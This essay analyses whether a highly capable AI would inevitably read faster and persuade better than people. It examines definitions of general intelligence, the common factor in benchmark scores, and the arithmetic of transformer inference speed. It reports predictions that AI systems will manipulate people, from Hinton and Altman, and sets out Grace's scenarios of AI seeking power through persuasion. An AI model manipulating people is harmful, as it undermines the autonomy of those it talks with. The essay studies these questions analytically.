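# Whether Advanced AI Must Read Faster and Persuade Better Than Humans

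## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to test it

A general AI is a computer system that performs well across many different cognitive tasks, rather than only one, such as playing chess or sorting mail. People who write about such systems, whether hopeful or alarmed, often assume that a highly capable one would read whole literatures in minutes and persuade people better than any human could. Both predictions may be right, but it is less clear where these abilities would come from. They might follow from general capability itself, so that anyone who built a capable enough system would get a fast reader and a strong persuader whether they wanted one or not. Or they might depend on particular decisions about how to build, train and deploy the system, in which case other decisions would give a different result.

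Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who spent decades developing the neural networks behind current AI, has stated the assumption plainly. In an American television interview, which Fortune (2023) reported, he predicted that AI systems would manipulate people. He said they would be "very good at convincing" because they would have learned from every novel ever written and all of Machiavelli. In another statement, reported by Storyboard18, he argued that the systems already know so much more than people that anyone who debated them would lose, and that they will be better manipulators once they are emotionally smarter too.

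These two reasons lead to different predictions. Suppose a company trained a system that was equally capable overall, but on a library with no novels, speeches or political history. That system should persuade less well if Hinton's remark about Machiavelli gives the right explanation, but almost as well if the explanation is intelligence.

### Four claims

Here, "highly capable" means that a system matches or beats skilled people on most cognitive tasks. The assumption consists of four claims about such a system.

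1. It would read faster: it would take in more text per minute than a human reader.

2. It would read better: given the same texts, it would understand, remember and weigh them more accurately.

3. It would persuade faster: it would bring about a given change of mind in less time, or in more people at once.

4. It would persuade better: with the same time and the same number of words, it would change a person's attitude or behaviour more than a human persuader could.

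Speed and quality need separate treatment because either can occur without the other. An office scanner, for example, can capture a page in a second without any comprehension. Speed and quality are harder to separate in persuasion, because a persuader who writes ten times as much in the same time also presents more arguments. An observer who sees only the result may then attribute to the quality of the arguments an effect that came from writing speed. All four claims also leave open which human is the standard of comparison, and outreading an average undergraduate is much easier than outreading a specialist in her own field.

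### By definition, in nearly every design, or only today

Someone who asserts one of these claims might mean any of three things, which differ greatly in strength.

The claim might be true by definition. If "highly capable" meant better than every human at every cognitive task, including persuasion, then a highly capable AI would necessarily persuade better than humans. But the label would then be useless for predicting persuasive ability, because nobody could apply it to a system without first checking how well the system persuades. If the definition said "most tasks" instead of "every task", it would imply nothing about persuasion in particular. Neither definition implies anything about speed unless it counts the time taken as part of the performance.

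Alternatively, the claim might be true of nearly every design that anyone could build. Design here covers everything the makers choose: architecture, hardware, training, instructions and limits on use. Most of these systems do not exist, so a survey of current products cannot establish the claim. Establishing it requires an argument from physics, mathematics or the nature of the task, or evidence from designs that differ greatly from one another.

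The weakest version is that the claim is true of the systems that exist now, which measurement can settle.

The weakest version does not imply the stronger ones, though it is easily mistaken for them. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight prominent models that three American companies and China's Alibaba released within ten days. All eight are closed, meaning the makers keep the trained model on their own servers and customers cannot download it. This does not show that secrecy is part of what "capable" means, or that nearly every capable system must be secret. Any of the four companies could publish its models tomorrow without making them less capable. The eight are closed because their makers made the same commercial choice.

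Current systems could all read fast or persuade well because they are built alike. The leading ones are all language models, trained on heavily overlapping text and then trained further to be useful to customers, so eight of them are closer to one design than to eight. Counterexamples are stronger evidence. A single highly capable system that persuaded poorly would refute the claim that such systems persuade well by definition, and several, built in different ways, would cast serious doubt on the claim that nearly every design persuades well.

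### A test for a general property

To test whether an ability belongs to general capability, we can hold general capability fixed, change the design, and see whether the ability changes. The ability depends on design if it changes, and is a general property of capable systems if it stays the same across many such changes.

A calculator multiplies two eight-digit numbers in a fraction of a second. With a slower chip, it would get the same answers but take longer, so its speed comes from the hardware. This kind of speed does not require general capability, since a calculator has almost none and still multiplies faster than any mathematician.

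Two women of equal general ability can differ in whether they speak French because one grew up hearing it in Lyon and the other grew up in Leeds. General capability does not guarantee knowledge of French, so French fails the test. But the woman from Leeds could learn it, and the more able she is, the sooner she will. What someone can do now is a separate question from what she could come to do, and for an AI that could train or build other systems, the two might differ greatly.

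The test cannot be carried out on some abilities. A person who could not follow an argument would also do badly at law, mathematics and planning, so nobody could remove that ability without lowering her general capability. An ability that cannot be separated from the others in this way counts as a general property. The test can also give partial results, since a change of design may alter an ability only slightly or only within limits.

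### Language models

A language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a short word or part of a longer one, and averages about three quarters of an English word. The program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the function again, building the reply one token at a time. Developers pay by the token for both the text they send to a model and the text it returns (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

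The function contains a huge number of adjustable values, called weights, which training adjusts. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. When it gives too low a probability to the token that comes next, the training program shifts the weights slightly to raise that probability. Researchers measure success by log-perplexity, where lower is better. For a text of N tokens, it is −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A model that always gave equal probability to four tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 4, or a log-perplexity of log 4. "Scale" refers to the size of the model and the amount of computation used to train it.

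Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, for instance as a helpful assistant or as a persuader. One common method is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a successful attempt. It works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) draws this contrast from reporting by MIT Technology Review.

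Pre-training and post-training can contribute very unequally to what a model can do. OpenAI recently published the log-perplexity of its successive models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on this measure. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and from the move to "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate working before they answer. The figures are uncertain, because scores are not comparable between models that divide text into tokens differently, and OpenAI concedes that it measured on a small amount of text. Pre-training has also begun to improve again since GPT-5.3. Still, if Mowshowitz is even roughly right, two models can learn nearly the same things in pre-training and differ greatly in what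 they can do.

When used, the model receives a prompt, which is the text a user supplies, often preceded by standing instructions from the maker. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. According to TecAdmin, that model's context window is one million tokens, which is about 750,000 words, or roughly a hundred research papers of ordinary length.

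"Reading" can mean two things for a language model. Hinton's system that has learned from every novel read them during training, and what it learned is spread through its weights. A system that reads a literature in minutes on request does so through its context window, which holds the text itself. Engineers could improve either kind of reading without changing the other.

### Applying the test to real systems

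Holding general capability fixed requires measuring it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, uses nine tests and weights four categories equally: knowledge work, coding, science, and a general group of hard questions and factual recall. None of the nine tests measures whether anybody changed their mind, so a high score is not direct evidence of persuasive ability. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) also caution in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often cover only what is easy to grade, and that companies sometimes train their models to the test.

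With those reservations, the indices allow a rough version of the experiment. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch's scale and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, while Fable led in software by 167 to 164. These margins are narrow. Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, are level on Epoch's index, according to Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. But the gap was wider when Artificial Analysis had models control a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100 and Fable 5.2 scored 57.5. Writing is closer to persuasion than robotics is, and Every, a company whose 30-person team tries out new models on its own work, called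 GPT-6.2 Astra a step back for writing, though that is one team's impression. Two rival models also differ in many ways at once, so these comparisons can show that an ability varies at equal capability, but not which choice made it vary.

A cleaner comparison keeps the same model and changes only its speed. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2, in which the same model produces output up to 2.5 times as quickly at double the price. Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thought this remarkably good value. A model's writing speed therefore depends partly on what the customer pays, and it fails the test much as the calculator's speed did. Laurente-Ticong describes a similar result with physical robot arms controlled by Astra. New control software let Astra send several commands without waiting for a fresh response each time, and the median time to stand three bottles upright fell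 from 16.6 minutes to 4. Successes also rose from five in ten attempts to ten in ten, though this comparison is weaker because there were so few attempts.

A model does not have a single level of general capability, because its scores depend on its effort setting and on the software around it, called a harness. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the Artificial Analysis index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs about ten times as much per task. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, Mowshowitz records a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with one harness and 70.3% with another. Anyone who compares two designs at "equal capability" has to state the effort setting and harness, or a difference caused by extra computation will look like a difference in design.

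### Ability, tendency and permission

The four claims concern what a system can do, not what it tends to do or what its makers permit. The word "would" in "a capable AI would persuade better" could refer to any of the three.

Permission is the easiest to separate out. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic sells one underlying model as Fable 5.2 to general customers and as Mythos 5.2, with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, to organisations that pass vetting. OpenAI likewise restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. If Fable would not help a member of the public with some piece of security work, that person would learn about Anthropic's rules but very little about what the model can do.

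A system's tendency is what it does when nothing forbids or requires it. *Artificial Influence* (2023), a paper on AI-driven persuasion, points out that systems may persuade people even when nobody explicitly designed them to. The reverse also happens. A system might be able to argue very well for a policy but, because of its training, answer every political question with a balanced list.

One clear success therefore proves an ability, but a failure may come from inability, disinclination or a rule. To establish that a system cannot persuade, testers would have to try other prompts, higher effort and perhaps further training, and see it fail each time. The same applies to testing for a general property. Limits on use are part of a model's design, so a company can stop a capable model from producing propaganda by blocking requests for it, but the model may still be able to persuade.

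### The leading systems in late 2026

The strongest models of November 2026 do a great deal of skilled work, but unevenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents, models that carry out many steps without supervision, complete 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Its estimates of their success by kind of work range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's offices, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Judgement also remains a weak point. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in a test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

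## The argument from general capability, premise by premise

People who expect a capable AI to outread and out-argue everyone rarely set out their reasons in order. The usual argument has four premises.

1. A highly capable general AI matches or exceeds people across cognitive tasks.

2. Reading and persuading are cognitive tasks, made of language, knowledge, inference and the ability to model other people.

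3. Skill in the parts carries over to the whole.

4. Nothing holds a machine to human speed.

The claims that such an AI would read and persuade better depend on premises 1 to 3. The claims that it would do both faster also depend on premise 4.

### How definitions decide the matter

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this debate much of its vocabulary in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains of interest. He also lists six abilities that a full superintelligence would have, including "social manipulation", which covers modelling people's psychology and persuading them. A superintelligence in his sense therefore persuades better than people by stipulation.

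The definition leaves open whether the systems companies build will be superintelligences in this sense or will have most of the six abilities but lack one. Bostrom was unsure whether a system with most of the abilities could lack one for long.

Under weaker definitions, an AI could qualify as advanced without persuading better than humans. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system could meet that standard in accounting, programming and logistics and still be worse at selling than a good salesman. A definition based on average performance has the same problem, because a system that scored 95 out of 100 on nine abilities and 30 on persuasion would still average 88.5.

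Google DeepMind researchers Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties and propose comparing a system with people on each, rather than averaging across them. The faculty closest to persuasion is social cognition, which they treat as a composite of more basic faculties. But someone can understand people well without being good at changing their minds. The framework also lacked tests when Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced it in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, so they opened a public competition to create them.

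In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). They based this standard on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used map of human mental abilities. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) lists seven of the theory's most studied abilities, including reading and writing and the speed of simple mental work. A system that met the standard on all seven would, by definition, read about as well as an educated adult, and probably about as fast. Persuasion is not among the seven. Even if it were, the system would only have to match an educated adult, who is usually less persuasive than a trial lawyer.

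### Bostrom's three forms, and what each could reach

Bostrom distinguishes three ways to exceed human intelligence, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, though it need not be faster at the work they can do.

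A speed superintelligence would read far faster than a person, but it would understand what it read no better than a person who had been given enough time. In conversation, it could spend the equivalent of hours planning each reply. That might help a good deal, although its talent for persuasion would still be at a human level.

A collective superintelligence could hand one paper to each of ten thousand members. Some of them would then have to combine the results, and might miss a contradiction between two papers because no member had read both. It could also hold ten thousand conversations at once, but it could not divide a single conversation so easily. The guide makes a similar point about looking up a fact online. Someone working at ten times the speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would be only slightly faster than one.

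A quality superintelligence might find something in a literature that no human reader could, and take a year to do it.

Bostrom calls the tasks a system can do itself its direct reach, and those it could come to do by building or improving other systems its indirect reach. The three forms differ in direct reach, but he argues that they have the same indirect reach because each could eventually create the others. According to the book-summary site SoBrief, he also holds that a system with enough skill at amplifying intelligence has every other intellectual ability within its indirect reach. If someone points to a capable system that reads slowly or argues badly, defenders of the argument can reply that the system could build what it lacks.

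But indirect reach is easy to achieve. Human engineers have built machines that take in text far faster than any engineer can, so fast reading is within people's indirect reach too, yet nobody concludes that people are fast readers. Building a second system also takes hardware, time and permission, and a company that had deliberately made its model a poor persuader would have an obvious reason to refuse permission. The builder must also be good at AI research, which a system that excelled at law, medicine and history might not be.

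### What reading and persuading consist of

Few would deny that reading is a cognitive task, but a test of general language ability may measure only part of it. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), an analysis of 60 models on 44 tasks, separated long-document comprehension from general language understanding and found that the two followed different patterns across tasks and models. A model that answers questions about a paragraph very well may therefore do worse with a book, yet people usually assume that advanced AI will read whole literatures.

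Persuasion raises a harder objection, because people are moved partly by things unrelated to the persuader's mental abilities. A patient may take advice from her own doctor that she would ignore from a stranger who used the same words. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), an essay on gaps in the argument that AI threatens human survival, lists money, social standing, allies and evident trustworthiness among the things besides intelligence that help people gain power. An AI system may lack all of them. In one of the essay's scenarios, AI systems are very persuasive speakers but win little power because most people understand what they are after.

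Defenders of the premise have two good replies. The first is that a human stranger in a text conversation also has little standing, so comparing the two mostly means comparing what they write. The second is that an AI system could gain standing by working through a person or organisation that the audience already trusts. But the first reply limits the claim to written exchanges between strangers, and the second makes the result depend on how people deploy the system.

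### The common factor in benchmark scores

Premise 3, that skill in the parts carries over to the whole, has the most supporting data. The method for studying it comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed a single underlying variable to explain this, which he called *g*, or general intelligence. Researchers now run the same analysis with language models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests.

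Researchers start with a table that has one row for each model and one column for each of K tests. They rescale each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the total variance is K. They then find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, which is called the first principal component. If its variance is λ₁, it accounts for λ₁/K of the total variance. When every pair of tests has the same correlation r, λ₁ equals 1 + (K − 1)r. The share would therefore be one twelfth for twelve unrelated tests and about 75% for twelve tests that all correlated at 0.73. Factor analysis, a related method, is meant to explain only the variation that the tests have in common, and usually gives a somewhat lower figure.

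Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near-copies, which left 591. They used twelve tests of reasoning, mathematics, specialised knowledge and reading. Every pair of tests correlated positively, and the mean correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with the usual 40 to 50% in people.

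Other teams have found a similar pattern. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analysed 77 models from 21 families and found that the first component explained nearly 80% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports 80% for 14 models on 950 measures, compared with 9% when the scores were randomly shuffled.

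Ruan and colleagues also tested something close to premise 3, using agent tasks, which combine several simpler skills. They used only models weaker than GPT-3.5 to fit a formula that predicts performance on these tasks from scores on simple benchmarks, and it accurately predicted GPT-4's performance. If persuasion works the same way, simple benchmark scores should predict it too. But the parallel is loose, because the skill that mattered most for the agent tasks was programming, which has no obvious bearing on persuasion.

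Their work also connects the common factor with scale. They found that, within a family of models, a model's score S on each main component follows S ≈ θ log C + ν, where C is the computation used in training and θ and ν are constants for that family. The fit was very close for the first component (R² above 0.9), and the relation generally held for the second and third. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) gives a different result for models on a public leaderboard, where the best attainable level of the first component rose with computation but those of the second and third were almost flat. If that is right, extra computation mostly improves the general component and might not improve an ability that depends on something else.

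### What the factor leaves out

Neither Ilić and Gignac nor Ruan and colleagues measured a model's speed or whether it changed anyone's mind. Ilić and Gignac note that researchers had not yet compared language models on processing speed, although it is a standard part of testing people. The two studies therefore bear directly on only one of the four claims, that a capable AI would read better, and the passages they used were short.

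If persuasion did correlate with the general factor at 0.73, the factor would account for 53% (0.73²) of the differences in persuasiveness between models, leaving 47% to other causes.

A more basic limit is that correlations between models contain no information about people. Taking forty points off every model's score on one test would leave all the correlations unchanged. A model could therefore be the most persuasive of its generation, as the factor predicts, and still do worse than a competent market trader. Showing that it beats people requires testing people too. Existing scales can't replace that comparison. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI capability is related to capability itself but not identical to it, so equal steps on an index need not be equal improvements.

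Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and basic text prediction. Together these explained 82% of the variation. Comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51, so each accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. The statistical fit was poor with so few models, and the researchers advise caution. Even Ilić and Gignac needed a second, weaker factor for the tests of reading and knowledge. Scores on that factor stopped improving with model size beyond 15 to 20 billion weights, while scores on the general factor kept rising slowly.

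These disagreements come partly from the choice of tests and models, as the *ADELE technical blog* argues. A set of similar tests will yield one strong factor almost automatically. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge this about their own set, which contained no spatial tests, so they declined to call their factor general intelligence. The choice of method also matters because, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a latent-factor model can be tested against the data but a principal component cannot. People easily mistake a large first component, which summarizes the scores well, for an explanation of them.

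### Would the factor survive a change of design?

A common factor describes the population in which researchers found it. At ordinary schools, pupils with high marks in French tend to have high marks in chemistry, partly because good schools teach both subjects well. This correlation is real, but it depends on what schools choose to teach. If a school dropped French, its best chemistry pupils would know no French.

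Language models, too, have similar architectures and training text. Krakauer notes that their makers also train with the same benchmarks in mind, and that later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, which raises every correlation. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from the scores of 19 models on five tests, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Most of the common factor remained, so the trend over time cannot fully explain it.

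Krakauer also reports that the factor weakened once companies began to build reasoning models. On four tests, its share fell from 92% for models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024. The later group contained only four models, so this is little more than a hint. As a further sign of specialisation, he reports that most pairs of tests correlated negatively after he subtracted the common factor, with a mean of −0.24. But the subtraction alone produces about that number, because when five tests count almost equally towards the factor, what remains for each model must sum to nearly zero, which forces the mean correlation to about −1/4. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated positively (+0.59), while graduate-level science and school arithmetic had a strong negative correlation (−0.80).

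Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, many abilities each take separate work, and models improve at all of them together because customers want them all and developers work on each one. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but in a contingent world a model would become a strong persuader only if somebody worked on persuasion or something close to it.

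Epoch's data slightly favour the contingent world. The first component explained about half the variation, and a second was of borderline significance. Models that scored high on the second were good at operating computers and carrying out office tasks, and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch takes this to reflect Anthropic's priorities, which would make it an effect of design. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* gives evidence for the opposite view, because it found that the variation outside the first component was spread over many small components, with no second dimension of capability.

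A result from Burnell, Hao and colleagues comes closer to testing a change of design. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse prediction of ordinary text (−0.50). One design choice thus appears to have moved two abilities in opposite directions. This is not very surprising, since training a model to answer questions does little to keep it good at predicting the next word of a tweet. The common factor disappears altogether outside language models. For example, AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, played better than any human but could do nothing else.

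Based on this evidence, it is reasonable to expect that if the next language model similar to current ones reasons better, it will also read better. The evidence is much weaker that this would hold for nearly every capable system anyone could build, and even weaker for persuasion, which the main studies did not measure.

### Scarce feedback

Persuasion in particular might lag, partly because success is slow to confirm, which hampers reinforcement learning. To find out whether a model has persuaded someone, a developer has to ask that person's opinion before and after, ask again some weeks later to see whether the change lasted, and do the same with a control group, because people also change their minds for other reasons.

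Developers can work around the scarcity of feedback on persuasion. Pre-training text already includes many attempts at persuasion, some with the outcome attached, such as forum threads in which the person who asked reports a change of mind. A company with millions of users can count purchases and donations. It can also train a second model to predict which replies people will find convincing, and use the predictions to guide the first. The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information* describes a large experiment on political persuasion that used this last method with some success. A predictor can be wrong about people, though, and a model trained against it will also learn its mistakes. Money and effort can therefore reduce the problem, but someone has to decide to spend them as part of the design.

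### Natural selection and the human standard

People have always depended on one another's cooperation, and those who could win allies, partners and followers presumably left more descendants. If so, natural selection favored skill at persuasion for a very long time, but never skill at calculus. The human standard would then be unusually high in persuasion and low in mathematics, and AI might overtake the best mathematicians long before it overtook the best persuaders.

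In a passage that organism.earth reproduces, Bostrom suggests that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and filled that niche because they got there first. This is a good answer to the idea that human intelligence as a whole is near some limit. It is a weaker answer to the same idea about persuasion, because humans have been persuading each other for much longer than they have had a technological civilization.

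Natural selection prepared people to persuade face to face, in small groups whose members knew one another. Writing to strangers is too recent for selection to have had much effect on how well people do it. The human standard for persuasion might therefore be very high in person but fairly ordinary in text chat.

Selection presumably acted on listeners too, since people who could be talked into anything would have fared badly. Their resistance makes persuasion harder for both humans and machines, and it is relevant to a separate dispute about whether persuasion has a ceiling. Grace uses the word "headroom" for the gap between human performance and the best possible performance, which is zero in noughts and crosses. She expects plenty of headroom in tasks where working twice as fast is twice as good and thinking time is the bottleneck. Much of reading fits this description. She is less sure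 about influence over people, and in one of her scenarios advertisements improve but people soon get better at resisting them. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom in the areas that matter, but she does not find this obvious.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expected the reverse of the evolutionary order. In October 2023 he warned that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. His forecast is weak evidence because he made it in a social media post without a supporting argument, though he was well placed to know what OpenAI's models could do.

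The two predictions conflict about which ability comes first, but both treat persuasion and general capability as separable. If persuasion were just general capability applied to people, neither could develop far ahead of the other. If Altman is right, a system can persuade superbly without high general capability. Every highly capable system might still persuade superbly, having acquired the skill as its general capability grew. The evolutionary argument does threaten the conclusion that all such systems persuade superbly, because it allows for a system that exceeds people at most cognitive tasks but persuades less well than the best human persuaders.

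### From "nothing prevents it" to "it would"

Premise 4, that nothing holds a machine to human speed, is plainly true of the hardware. *Superintelligence 5* gives Bostrom's estimate that electronic components are ten million times faster than neurons. But the premise establishes only that fast machines are possible. Boats aren't limited to walking pace either, yet many rowing boats are slower than a person walking. We would also need to show that capable designs are fast to conclude that a capable AI *would* read faster than people.

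In persuasion, the premise applies to only one of the two parties. A model may write a 300-word reply in a few seconds, but an adult still needs more than a minute to read it and may want a week to think it over. The model can save more time by talking to many people at once, though the number of people depends on how many copies its owner pays to run.

Reading doesn't require waiting for anyone else, and even Grace, who doubts much else in the case for powerful AI, is inclined to agree with this part of the argument. Her best guess is that AI systems easily do better than people at extracting information from humanity's stored knowledge. But she adds that people also learn by copying habits and customs and by inheriting things such as factories, which embody knowledge their owners may never have seen written down. A system that only reads would miss that knowledge, however fast it read.

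## Reading speed, and whether every capable design would have it

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) provides a human baseline for comparison with machines. It pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found an average of 238 words per minute for silent reading of English non-fiction. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words per minute. People read fiction slightly faster, at an average of 260, because its words are shorter. Psychologists had long quoted 300 as the average reading speed, partly because some early experiments used short, easy passages.

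A reader's eyes rest on one spot for about a quarter of a second, take in seven or eight letters, and jump to the next spot. Four rests a second at seven letters each come to 1,680 letters a minute, or about 280 words. This makes the eyes look like the bottleneck, but Brysbaert points out that reading rates also match the fastest speech people can follow. *A Lingering Question Addressed*, a study that compared the two directly, found them highly similar. The limit may therefore lie in how the brain processes language, whether the words arrive by eye or by ear. Taking eye movements away does help some readers. When experimenters flash words one after another at the same point, the fastest confirmed rate with comprehension is about 800 words per minute, according to Education Progress' *Does reading speed matter?*

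At 238 words per minute, reading a 10,000-word research paper takes 42 minutes. That speed is about 5.3 language-model tokens per second.

### How a transformer takes in a document

Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. When a user supplies a document, the program splits it into tokens, about 13,300 for a 10,000-word paper, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, a step called attention brings information from earlier tokens into each vector, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately.

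An attention layer computes three shorter vectors from each token's vector, called the query, the key and the value. For token i, it multiplies the query qᵢ with the key kⱼ of every token j up to and including i, which gives a score for how relevant j is to i. A standard formula turns these scores into positive weights aᵢⱼ that add up to 1, and the result for token i is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. In "The committee rejected the proposal because it cost too much", the layer might give "proposal" a large weight when it processes "it", so that the new vector for "it" includes information about the proposal. Each layer has many units called heads, which do this in parallel.

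The chips can take all 13,300 tokens through the first layer together, then through the second, and so on. This is possible because the whole document is available from the start, and the first layer's result for token 9,000 depends only on the first 9,000 tokens. A model with 80 layers therefore processes its input in 80 successive stages, however long the document is. A longer document requires more arithmetic in each stage, but engineers can spread that arithmetic over more chips.

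The program does have to generate tokens in order, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. A reply of 1,000 tokens requires 1,000 passes through all 80 layers. The program stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to reprocess the document on every pass.

### Why output is slower than input

Generation is slower than input processing partly because the model must produce tokens in order, and partly because the computer has to move the model's weights from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Moving the weights once is enough to process thousands of input tokens together, but only enough to generate one token for each user, so the computer has to move them all again for the next token.

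Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the time for each stage as the longer of the time needed for arithmetic and the time needed to move data. It uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights that take up 500 gigabytes, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips that can move 576 terabytes a second. Moving all the weights once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. With one user, reading 8,000 tokens would need about 1 millisecond of arithmetic, while writing 1,000 tokens would require moving the weights 1,000 times, which would take 868 milliseconds. These figures assume ideal performance. When Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 real test runs, the hardware achieved about 65% of its rated arithmetic speed and 30% of its rated memory speed, and each token written took an additional 5 milliseconds.

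The gap is also large on older hardware. According to *SARATHI* (2023), generating a token can take up to 200 times as long as processing an input token when the hardware serves one request at a time. Operators narrow the gap by batching many users' requests, so that each time the hardware loads the model's weights it produces a token for every user, though no one user's reply arrives sooner. *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve* (2024) found that batching greatly raises the throughput of generation but hardly changes that of input processing, which already keeps the arithmetic circuits busy.

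Another technique, speculative decoding, replaces some of the slow token-by-token generation with faster parallel processing. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, much as it would process input. The large model keeps the tokens that match its own choices. Epoch AI estimates that this roughly triples generation speed when moving the weights is the bottleneck.

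Each input token takes little time to process, but a long document has many tokens. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that, in its tests, processing the input took more of the total time than generating the output once the input passed about 2,000 tokens.

### One paper, worked through

Consider a dense model, meaning one that uses all its weights for every token, with 70 billion weights. Each weight contributes one multiplication and one addition per token, so taking in a 10,000-word paper requires

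2 × 70 billion × 13,300 ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁵ operations.

On hardware that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, this takes 4.7 seconds, compared with 42 minutes for a person. The model is about 540 times faster.

The calculation leaves out attention. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) notes that this is often reasonable for large models, though its own tests used a context of only 2,048 tokens. Attention takes about 2(d_k + d_v) × context length × heads × layers operations per token, where d_k and d_v are the lengths of the key and value vectors. With 80 layers, 64 heads and vectors of length 128, a common layout at this size, attention adds about half a second for the paper. But the model compares every token with all those before it, so doubling the document's length quadruples this part of the work. At around 107,000 tokens, or eight papers, attention takes as many operations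 as the rest of the model. A million tokens would take about an hour, and the model would then be reading about 50 times as fast as a person, down from 540 times.

The assumed hardware speed is modest by current standards. At 65% efficiency, each chip in Epoch AI's example could perform about 6.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 times the assumed rate, but only with numbers stored in a compact four-bit format. At that speed, one chip could do the arithmetic for the paper in 0.3 seconds.

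More importantly, the estimate leaves out the time reasoning models spend writing out their working after they process the text, which is the slow part. If the model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning about the paper at 50 tokens per second, this adds 400 seconds and reduces its speed advantage from 540 times to about 6 times.

| Reasoning written (tokens) | Total time for the paper | Lead over a 42-minute reader |
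|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 seconds | 540 times |
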